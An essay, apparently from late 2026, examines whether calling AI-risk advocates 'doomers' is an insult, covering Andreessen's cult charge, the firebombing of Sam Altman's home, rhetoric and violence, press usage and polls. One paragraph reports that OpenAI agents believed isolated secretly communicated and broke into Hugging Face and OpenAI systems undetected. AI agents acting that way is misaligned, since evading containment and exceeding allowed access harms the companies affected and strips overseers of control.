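The literary scholar Alan Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but in his notes on Andreessen's essay he objects that shouting "YOU'RE IN A CULT" doesn't answer the question of whether it will. This is slightly unfair to Andreessen, who also argues that AI is no more alive than a toaster and so can't want to kill anybody. But the strength of that argument doesn't depend on whether the people who reject it have any connection to a cult.

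Journalists picked up the charge at once. The same day, SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Andreessen had placed "doomers" in "apocalypse cults", and Silicon Republic ran the headline *A16z's Marc Andreessen speaks out against AI doomer cults*. Doom Debates began only in 2024, so it can't have provoked the charge. The dates don't rule out that rationalists helped provoke it, since they had been joking about p(doom) for years by then, or that people who adopted the label later made it more convincing.

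### Prophecy, jargon and membership

Anyone who warns of extinction will sound somewhat like a prophet. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse*, an article from the Social Science Research Council, lists the usual stages of an apocalyptic story: someone foretells a cataclysm, a period of trials follows, and then humanity's survival is at stake. The 2023 statement on extinction has the first and last of these stages, though nobody had to call themselves a doomer to sign it. The trials fit less well, because in the traditional story they usually leave only the worthy alive, and nobody in the AI debate expects an uncontrolled superintelligence to spare the people who worried about it.

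Someone who gives a p(doom) of 25% thinks the end probably won't come, unlike a prophet who is sure that it will. In that respect, the number makes advocates look less like a sect. But the word "doom" still has religious associations, since "doomsday" originally meant the Day of Judgement, and this makes them look more like one.

The jokers have given critics real evidence that the movement has a private language. Advocates used p(doom) partly to show that they belonged to the group, and a newcomer to Shapira's show has to learn what the Doom Train is. Marketplace, an American public radio programme, still had to explain p(doom) to its audience in October 2026. But doctors and sailors have jargon too, and Andreessen doesn't mention p(doom) in his passage about cults. He discusses "AI safety", "AI alignment" and "AI notkilleveryoneism" elsewhere in the essay, and says that the last of these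 is "at least clear". "Doomer" is hardly private language, since advocates took it from outsiders and almost anyone can guess what it means.

Calling oneself a doomer probably suggests a sect mainly by implying a division between insiders and outsiders, because "I'm a doomer" sounds like a claim to belong to a group. Critics had already made this division, as Andreessen did when he wrote of "AI risk doomers", but someone who adopts the name agrees that it exists. Shapira uses the name in a less sect-like way, because he spends much of his time trying to get outsiders to debate him.

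### A picnic in San Francisco

A Marketplace journalist attended a Sunday picnic about slowing AI down. The organizer, Dony Christie, chose a park between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI, hoping that people from the two companies might "work out a deal" there. A couple of dozen people came over the afternoon, from start-ups, large technology companies, research non-profits and activist groups. Some sat in a circle on a big blanket, which reminded the reporter of summer camp.

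Skye Gunasekaran, Matthew Khoriaty and Elliot Callender disagreed about how to respond to AI risk. Gunasekaran, who researches how AI agents work together, called safety an engineering problem and thought better cybersecurity would help a great deal, though she also supported international cooperation to slow the AI race. She saw plenty of reasons for concern "without even talking about the end of the world". Khoriaty wanted heavy regulation and wanted companies to be liable for the harm they cause, as people who keep dangerous animals are. Callender, who had spent more than a month protesting outside OpenAI, wanted advanced AI development to stop completely.

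Callender also said he now crosses at a crosswalk while cars are still coming at him. He would accept a one in 100 million chance of being hit to save 10 seconds, but not if he had "a lot more time left".

Callender's reasoning works by his own figures. If being hit means death, a one in 100 million risk shortens the life of someone with 50 years left by about 16 seconds on average, which is more time than he saves by crossing. For someone with 10 years left, the loss is only about three seconds, and crossing is worthwhile for anyone with less than about 32 years left. But the risk to a man walking in front of moving traffic is probably far higher than one in 100 million. At one in a million, crossing would be worthwhile only for someone with less than four months left. Callender has also ignored the driver, and the loss to his own cause if he is killed, since he plans to spend his life preventing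 extinction.

Few listeners will do the calculation. They will remember that a man walks into traffic because he thinks the end is near, which would sound just as odd if the word "doomer" didn't exist. The reporter treated the label as a response to such behaviour, remarking that "it's that kind of thing" that gets this crowd called doomers, usually not as a compliment.

The less startling sacrifices at the picnic are easier to defend. Khoriaty had turned down a job at Amazon that paid nearly $200,000 a year for a fellowship that paid a third as much, and Gunasekaran was wondering whether to drop her plans for a PhD. People in many professions accept low pay for work they think is important, and someone who believed that AI might soon kill everyone but changed nothing in his life could be accused of insincerity. Andreessen makes that accusation against people who warn about AI while building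 it: "watch their actions, not their words". If critics call advocates hypocrites for keeping well-paid jobs and fanatics for giving them up, nothing advocates do can count in their favour.

One picnic is a small sample, and journalists tend to keep the most striking quotation. In MIT Technology Review's December 2025 feature, by contrast, most of the people talk about timelines and policy, and the hint of a sect comes from the magazine's own joke about the apocalypse. In the trailer for the 2026 documentary *The AI Doc*, however, someone says he knows people working on AI risk who don't expect their children to reach high school. That remark could make viewers think of a sect even without the word "doomer".

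### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The accusation that the movement resembles a cult became more serious in the spring of 2026. Early on 10 April, a Molotov cocktail set fire to a gate at Altman's San Francisco home. Security staff put out the fire and nobody was hurt, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026). Soon afterwards, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters.

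Prosecutors say that Moreno-Gama threw the bomb. Federal prosecutors allege that he had travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman, threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters with everyone inside, and carried a document listing the names and addresses of AI executives (U.S. Department of Justice, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). The state charges include the attempted murder of Altman and of a security guard, and carry penalties from 19 years to life in prison.

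Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty on 5 May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, had called the case "a property crime at best" in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), which covers a hearing on 8 July, reports her saying that he had been in acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment. The court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which replaces prosecution with treatment, but the defence was not asking for it at that stage. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

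Two other matters are easy to confuse with the case against Moreno-Gama. In June, police were looking for a young woman who had called his hotel to request a late checkout, and they suspected that she might be a co-conspirator (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). Gunfire struck Altman's home a few days after the firebomb (Barr, 2026, *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail*), but Moreno-Gama was already under arrest.

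The prosecution and the defence broadly agree on what the accused man believed. Court filings quote his warning of "impending extinction", and Ward said the man had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the danger of AI (Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026)).

He also had a slight connection with PauseAI, an advocacy group, which said that he had no role in the organization but had joined its Discord forum about two years earlier. He posted about 34 messages there. None explicitly called for violence, although the group had flagged one as "ambiguous". The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes a message from early December: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." In reply, a moderator threatened to ban him if he called for violence. After the attack, PauseAI removed him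 from the forum, and Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, said that violence and intimidation "have no place in the conversation about the future of AI".

Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) has the words "20 year old ai doomer" in its web address. The accused man reportedly called himself "Butlerian Jihadist" on Discord, after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. That name describes a fighter, and choosing it doesn't show much interest in reclaiming "doomer".

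### Does apocalyptic talk lead to violence?

Jordyn Abrams argued in July 2026 that apocalyptic rhetoric about AI may be making violence against the technology industry more likely. In her view, people who think the end is near tolerate more risk, so they are more willing to support or commit extreme acts. Some also come to feel that ordinary moral rules no longer apply.

The first step is plausible, and Callender at his crosswalk is a mild example of it. But apocalyptic belief is too common to predict violence well. Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans thought they were living in the end times. That would be about 100 million adults, and almost none of them attack anyone.

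Advocates can't refute her just by pointing out that nearly all of them are peaceful, because a rare effect can still matter. Suppose ten million people believe that AI will probably cause extinction, and one in five million of them turns violent, which makes two attackers. If more frightening language doubled the rate, there would be four, and no survey would detect the difference.

Abrams relies mainly on analogies to show that language has such an effect, and some of them are loose. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, thought that industrial society was already a disaster, and his bombing campaign lasted nearly 20 years, which hardly suggests he thought time had run out. The Islamic State used its vision of the apocalypse to mobilize followers, whereas AI risk advocates are trying to prevent the catastrophe they warn about.

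The Zizians, whom Abrams describes as a cult-like group linked to six deaths, are a closer case. Their leader, Ziz LaSota, came out of the rationalist community, began to see AI as a threat to humanity and embraced violence to stop it. Abrams adds that LaSota isn't representative of that community. The group is still the best evidence for Andreessen's warning that such beliefs could lead a cult to violence, and advocates shouldn't dismiss it. But it shows that a cult can form near the movement, which is a much weaker claim than calling the movement itself a cult.

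Little of this concerns the label, and Abrams's examples of apocalyptic language would remain even if every self-described doomer dropped the name. She quotes Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic, none of whom adopts the label "doomer". She also mentions the investor Peter Thiel, who warned of a "luddite antichrist" and so seems to fear the opponents of technology. One of the remarks she quotes from Altman is that if AI goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong", which is also true of aeroplanes.

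The belief matters more, because the stakes can seem to justify almost anything. Reducing the chance of human extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average, counting only people alive today, and a reckless person might conclude that this would justify an attack. That calculation assumes the attack would reduce the risk, but it could easily increase it, since the company would appoint another executive, its rivals would carry on, and officials would have a reason to treat peaceful campaigners as a threat. People who believe they have found an exception to the rule against murder are also very often wrong, which is one reason to have the rule.

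Urgency fits Abrams's account best. Everyone on PauseAI's forum already thought AI was dangerous. The "close to midnight" message added the claim that there was no time left for what the group was doing. Someone who expects the danger next spring, rather than in 20 years, may decide that lawful methods such as elections and treaties are too slow. Fatalism would not have this effect, because a person who is sure that nothing can prevent extinction has no reason to attack anyone to prevent it.

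One message isn't enough to establish a person's motive, and if Ward is right about the psychosis, illness may explain far more than rhetoric does. The two explanations are compatible, since a person losing touch with reality may still take his fears from what he has been reading. Altman suggested that a critical profile of him in The New Yorker that week might also have played a part.

Abrams wants people to discuss AI on the basis of "facts and not fear" while remaining open about the risks. That advice is hard to follow for someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, because an accurate statement of that belief is frightening. Altman himself wrote in his blog post after the attack that fear and anxiety about AI were justified. He also asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", according to Local News Matters.

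Advocates can do some of this without hiding what they think. They can give dates only when they have good reasons for them, correct the dates that turn out wrong, and say each time what lawful action could still achieve. But Shapira's "we're doomed" suggests that lawful action has already failed, and "doomer" suggests the same thing less strongly.

### The advocates' replies

One reply advocates give to the comparison with a sect is that their claim is conditional and open to argument. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone will die if somebody builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, and they publish reasons that a critic can attack. This is a good reply to anyone who says the belief rests on faith, but a weaker one to the comparison itself, because religious prophecies can be conditional too. In the Bible, Jonah announces the destruction of Nineveh, the people repent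 and God spares the city. Some advocates are also more open to argument than others, and a person who has put the risk above 95% for years will seem closed-minded to outsiders even if he often debates critics.

Advocates can also reply, with strong evidence, that nearly all of them urge lawful action. Callender, who holds the most drastic views in the Marketplace report, was planning protests at the US Capitol. PauseAI warned Moreno-Gama about calls for violence four months before the attack. But this is a better reply to the fear that the movement is dangerous than to the suspicion that it is a sect, since many sects are peaceful, as Andreessen admits.

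The last reply is that some people use "doomer" as a joke. Sects usually demand reverence for their central belief, and one would be unlikely to set its prophecy of the end to music for a chorus of robots. People who can laugh at their own forecast probably have some distance from it.

This reply depends on the audience more than the others do. Jokes that only members understand can make a group seem more closed, and a stranger may find it disturbing that people who expect billions of deaths are selling merchandise. The irony is also lost when someone else repeats the word. Someone who first read "AI doomer" in coverage of the attack on Altman's home would have no reason to suspect that anyone used it as a joke.

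## Is "doomer" still an insult after the AI incidents of 2026?

Many people probably first heard the word "doomer" in September 2026, when extinction by AI became a subject of television interviews and opinion polls. The alarm had begun in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which the company thought it had isolated from one another, found a way to communicate and broke into Hugging Face and some of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it, according to Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*.

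On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, where he had worked for between six weeks and a few months after a period at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...". Within a week Amodei had called on the industry to slow down, and Altman and Musk had agreed with him. President Trump rejected the idea, and Vice President JD Vance wondered whether it was a "Trojan horse" to protect the biggest companies, according to an approving article in The Dossier.

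### Three readings

By then Shapira had been hosting Doom Debates for about two years, and advocates calling themselves "doomers" may have affected the word in one of three ways.

"Doomer" may have lost its force as an insult. If so, we would expect hostile uses to become rarer, neutral and proud uses to become more common, and critics who want to insult AI risk advocates to switch to another word.

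Adopting the label may instead have made the insult seem accurate. If so, we would expect critics to quote self-described doomers as proof that the movement is as gloomy as they always said, and listeners to trust a speaker less for using the word.

Or Shapira's choice of label may have made little difference, because the word's reputation depends on events. If so, "doomer" should sound more respectable after AI agents break into a company and less respectable after a disappointing product such as GPT-5.

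"Doomer" may have become more respectable because some advocates successfully adopted it or because the news was alarming. Evidence from one autumn can't easily show which, since both would have the same effect in a year like 2026. A quiet year would be a better test. If the improvement came from self-use, it should last, but if it came from the news, critics will go back to taunts about failed forecasts as soon as a new model disappoints.

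### How writers use the word

Fifteen articles from the autumn of 2026 give some idea of how writers now use "doomer", but they are not a representative sample. They come from a short list of likely pieces and from three searches of a news index for phrases containing the word. The searches could not find writers who avoid the word. Only one search was for people calling themselves doomers, and many of them were probably missed.

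Hostile uses of "doomer" are easy to find, and the complaint on the right has changed. In August 2025 Sacks said the doomers' forecast was wrong, whereas The Dossier now mainly accuses them of wanting power. Its article on the backlash calls them would-be "gatekeepers", and a companion piece argues that committed believers and AI executives both want the right people in charge. Dragu (2026), in *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm*, asks whether the warnings are an excuse for global control.

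The Dossier has a point about the burden on small companies, and it accepts that most doomers are sincere. But people who want nobody to build superintelligence would also stop the companies that are supposed to form the cartel. The Dossier answers that doomers who can't get a halt will settle for having their friends in charge, though it quotes nobody who says so.

Townhall's *Democratic Socialism Doomerism* (2026) attacks democratic socialists who want a moratorium on data centres. It quotes Merriam-Webster's definition of "doomer", which gives AI and the climate as examples and adds that doomers often believe "nothing can be done". But the politicians in the column are running for office on policies they want to enact, and one of them, Brad Lander, had warned only of a "non-negligible chance" of extinction. Although some self-described doomers campaign and make jokes, critics evidently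 still apply the fatalist definition to people it doesn't fit.

Socialists are divided. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really claiming that their work is supremely important and deserves enormous investment. *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* (Tenbarge, 2026) links "AI doomerism" to a campaign by billionaires to profit from panic. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) argues that the talk is convenient for executives, whether or not they believe it, because it came just as opposition to data centres and AI in classrooms was growing.

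Jacobin says the warnings haven't hurt business, while Lennard notes that AI stocks had fallen in the days before she wrote. Both can be right, since a few days of losses are small compared with several years of investment. But the fall is slight evidence against the view that each new warning is good for sales.

Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) make a more general version of the criticism in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, a reading list for people unsettled by what they call a "Doomerist tempest". They quote their own book, which describes doomers and boosters as "two sides of the same coin" because both believe that AI development is inevitable and that the result will be powerful. That description fits Amodei fairly well, but not Yudkowsky and Soares, who are asking governments to make sure that nobody builds superintelligence.

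Other writers use "doomer" simply to name a camp. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) uses it in the headline, and its summary contrasts Amodei, who rejects the label, with Jensen Huang. The German, Italian, Spanish, Polish and Hungarian editions kept the English word, but the French edition used "alarmistes" and the Portuguese "céticos" (sceptics). Blast's French article *IA : à qui profite la peur de la fin du monde ?* puts "doomers" in quotation marks and asks who profits from the fear. Africanews' *Egyptians speak on the future of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has a section headed "The doomers" and separately reports that their opponents talk of a doomsday "cult".

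The American broadcaster NPR was more wary of the word. Its guide to the factions, TPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, calls people who fear extinction "safetyists" and says other factions "often derisively" describe effective altruists as AI doomers. NPR thus reported the word as an insult without adopting it, in the same month that another news organization used it as an ordinary name.

Singal puts "doomer" in quotation marks at first and then drops them. In an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker, Alexander sets out Pinker's objections to the idea of superintelligence. The first begins with "Doomer scenarios" in square brackets, which suggests that Alexander supplied the word himself. He takes the danger seriously, so he was hardly trying to insult the people who fear it. But such use isn't much of a change, because AI safety researchers in Berkeley were already using the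 word among themselves.

In some articles, it is harder to tell whether "doomer" is an insult. Prospect uses "boosters or doomers" as ordinary names, although it rejects the claims of both. The Hinternet's *On Doomerism* suggests that doomerism is "a generic condition of the current moment in history" that attaches to one object after another, and that war would be a better object than AI. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) mentions an "outbreak in AI doomer vibes", but directs most of its ridicule at Musk and Altman.

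Only Borretti clearly calls himself a doomer, in an essay published on the day Coxon resigned. Shapira has carried on as before, asking two laid-off Hollywood producers for their p(doom) in *Sophie & Jess from Artificial Insanity* and taking them on the Doom Train.

The table lists a use as hostile if the writer mocks or discredits people with the word, even gently. If an article has no date, the table gives the period its contents suggest.

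| Article | Date in 2026 | How it uses the word | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dossier, on who controls AI | After 12 September | "Doomer cult members in San Francisco" | Hostile |
| Dossier, on the backlash | After 12 September | Doomers want to be "gatekeepers" | Hostile |
| Dragu | 14 September | "AI Doomer Wave" as a possible "Scheme for Control" | Hostile |
| Townhall | 13 October | "the latest doomerism folly" | Hostile |
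| Tenbarge | 12 September | "AI doomerism" alongside "AGI hype" | Hostile |
| Bender and colleagues | 17 September | "Doomerist tempest" | Hostile |
| The Hinternet | 8–15 September | Doomerism as a condition of the age | Mildly hostile |
| The Irish Times | 21 September | "AI doomer vibes" | Mildly hostile |
| Euronews | 15 September | "Doomers vs boosters" | Neutral |
| Africanews | 15 September | "The doomers" as a heading | Neutral |
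| TPR | September | Reports that others use it "derisively" | Neutral |
| Singal | Around 1 October | The "doomer" camp, then plain "doomers" | Neutral |
| Alexander | Autumn | "Doomer scenarios" | Neutral |
| Prospect | After 9 September | "boosters or doomers" | Neutral |
| Borretti | 8 September | "from AI optimist to AI doomer" | Self-applied |

Eight of the uses are hostile, six are neutral and one is self-applied. Two of the hostile uses are mild, and counting them as neutral would make the totals six, eight and one, so no conclusion should rest on which group is larger. Some people plainly still use "doomer" as an insult, but showing whether they do so less than they used to would require a similar collection from 2024 or 2025. The Atlantic and MIT Technology Review were already using the word neutrally in 2025.

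There is little sign here that critics exploit the fact that some advocates call themselves doomers. The Dossier and Townhall attack Coxon, Amodei, Altman, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, among others, by name, and none of these five is known for using the label for themselves. The Blaze's column about people who "proudly reclaim" the name is an exception. If critics thought self-description was damning, they would probably mention Shapira's singing robots more often, though they may never have heard of him.

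Even if AI risk advocates fully reclaimed "doomer", critics would still have other insults. Jacobin and Lennard use "doomsaying" in their headlines. TPR quotes a Defense Department post from September that begins, "Americanism, not effective altruism", so the name of a philanthropic movement can also serve as an insult.

The Hinternet gives some support to the idea that events matter most. It describes a "long slow progress" of AI doomerism from "marginal LessWrong forums" into the mainstream, and says that over the past few months, and certainly by the time of Coxon's posts, everyone seemed to be talking about it. (It also misattributes Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% to Coxon.) Prospect points out that Coxon and Hubinger said nothing new, because Bostrom, Stephen Hawking, Yudkowsky and Soares had given similar warnings for years. Something other than the message therefore probably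 explains the sudden attention. The attack on Hugging Face may be one reason. Another may be that Coxon had given up a job at one of the companies he accused, and the heads of rival companies then partly agreed with him.

People who warn of AI catastrophe may have been taken less seriously than the headlines suggest. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, describes attending a left-wing technology critic's book talk in the autumn and asking why activists who fear extinction and protesters against data centres seem so disconnected. The audience laughed. Wennerberg thinks few people outside a small community take the prophets seriously, and partly blames how they talk. In Wennerberg's examples, Hubinger announced his estimate as though it were "a fun little factoid", while the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris wrote a long post full of dry qualifications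 that put the chance at perhaps 20% that within a year AI would leave his readers dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. The point about tone is a good one, but the audience at the book talk was hardly a cross-section of the public.

### What the polls asked

The polls give a different impression, but they are easy to misread because their questions vary. YouGov (2023) asked Americans how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and repeated the question that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a survey from late 2024 with almost the same wording. Later polls instead asked how likely extinction was, or how large the risk was.

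| When | Who answered | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 US adults | 46% very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race |
| November 2023 | 1,989 US adults | 43% very or somewhat concerned |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 US adults | 36% very or somewhat concerned |
| May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered US voters | 27% thought extinction by AI was likely |
| 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity |

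The voters' figure comes from a poll by the magazine The Argument, and the last row adds up three answers from the Politico poll reported by The Blaze. Some of the rise from 27% to 63% may be due to a frightening summer, but the polls also offered different answers. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could easily call it "moderate" in September without having called it "likely" in June.

In *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter called YouGov reputable but thought that its repeated question, which asks people how concerned they are, probably biases the answers. The question does seem likely to raise concern, because it mentions a catastrophe that respondents may never have considered. But a constant bias would affect the trend less than the individual results, and the fall from 46% to 36% is too large to be sampling error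 alone.

Before the incidents, YouGov also asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, and 41% were at least somewhat concerned. In Britain, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked two days after Coxon's resignation whether this was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect". That differs from asking about concern, since a person may think a 1% risk is realistic without worrying much about it. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported rising concern after that week's warnings.

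CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a survey of 2,051 US adults on 16–18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use AI to harm others. The question was about harm, which need not mean extinction. Respondents mostly wanted AI to slow down, and very few wanted to stop it completely.

Some polls also show a political split. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found on 18–21 September that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious". But in the Politico poll, 17% on each side thought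 AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and CBS News found that views did not closely follow party.

Liberals and conservatives lived through the same events, but their views didn't move together, so events alone don't explain what people thought. Conservatives may have been listening to Trump and Sacks, or liberals may have come to distrust the technology companies for other reasons. "Doomer" may be turning into a partisan insult, and an advocate who adopts it could get quite different reactions from the two parties.

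### Concern about AI and trust in doomers

We can't tell from any of this what self-labelling achieved. By the time of the September polls, respondents could have heard about the attack, the resignation, Hubinger's estimate and the executives' appeals. The polls can't separate the label's effect from the effect of that news, because there is no comparison group of Americans who heard the same news in a country where nobody had ever called himself a doomer. Fear can also lead people to adopt the label. Borretti became frightened first and took the name afterwards, and if many people did the same, the number of self-described doomers would grow as concern rose, without their having caused any of the increase.

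Concern fell by ten percentage points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, the period in which p(doom) reached the newspapers and Shapira started his show. Timing alone is not good evidence that the show caused that fall or a later rise.

Other countries provide a rough comparison. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same Politico poll, says that the pollsters questioned more than 2,000 people in each of six countries: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. Between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 45% to 51% wanted a pause. The news reached all six countries, but far fewer people in countries such as France and Spain can have watched an English-language debate show. If a few Americans' use of "doomer" had been an important cause of the concern, the gap between those countries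 and the United States would probably be much larger.

Some pollsters had also expected a crisis to move opinion. In the summer poll for The Argument, only 6% of voters ranked AI among their top two issues. In a conversation hosted by the magazine, Kobe Yank-Jacobs asked what would make the public care more about AI. He said he worried that the answer was "a crisis", and he didn't mention a better name for the people giving the warnings.

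Experiments are more useful than polls here because researchers can randomly assign what people see. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, PNAS, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about harms such as bias and misinformation, which worried them more than catastrophe did throughout.

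This is good evidence against one form of Lennard's complaint, since readers don't seem to worry less about other dangers when they worry about extinction. It doesn't refute her entirely, because senators have limited time and a hearing on superintelligence can still displace one on data centres. The study also didn't test the effect of the label, because Hoes and Gilardi varied the danger in the headline, not what the person warning about it was called.

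Testing the label would require a different comparison. Researchers could show everyone the same short talk on the risk of extinction but introduce the speaker to some viewers as "an AI doomer" and to others as "someone who works on AI risk". A third group could hear the speaker say "I'm a doomer", to separate the effect of the word from the effect of the speaker choosing it. Viewers would then say how much they trusted the speaker and how likely they thought extinction was. The researchers would need about 3,100 people in just two of these groups, about 1.5 times as many as CBS News surveyed, to have a good chance of detecting a drop in trust from 50% to 45%.

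Polls need to ask about trust and concern separately because the two can move in opposite directions. Most Americans in the Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but some of them might still have laughed with Wennerberg's audience.
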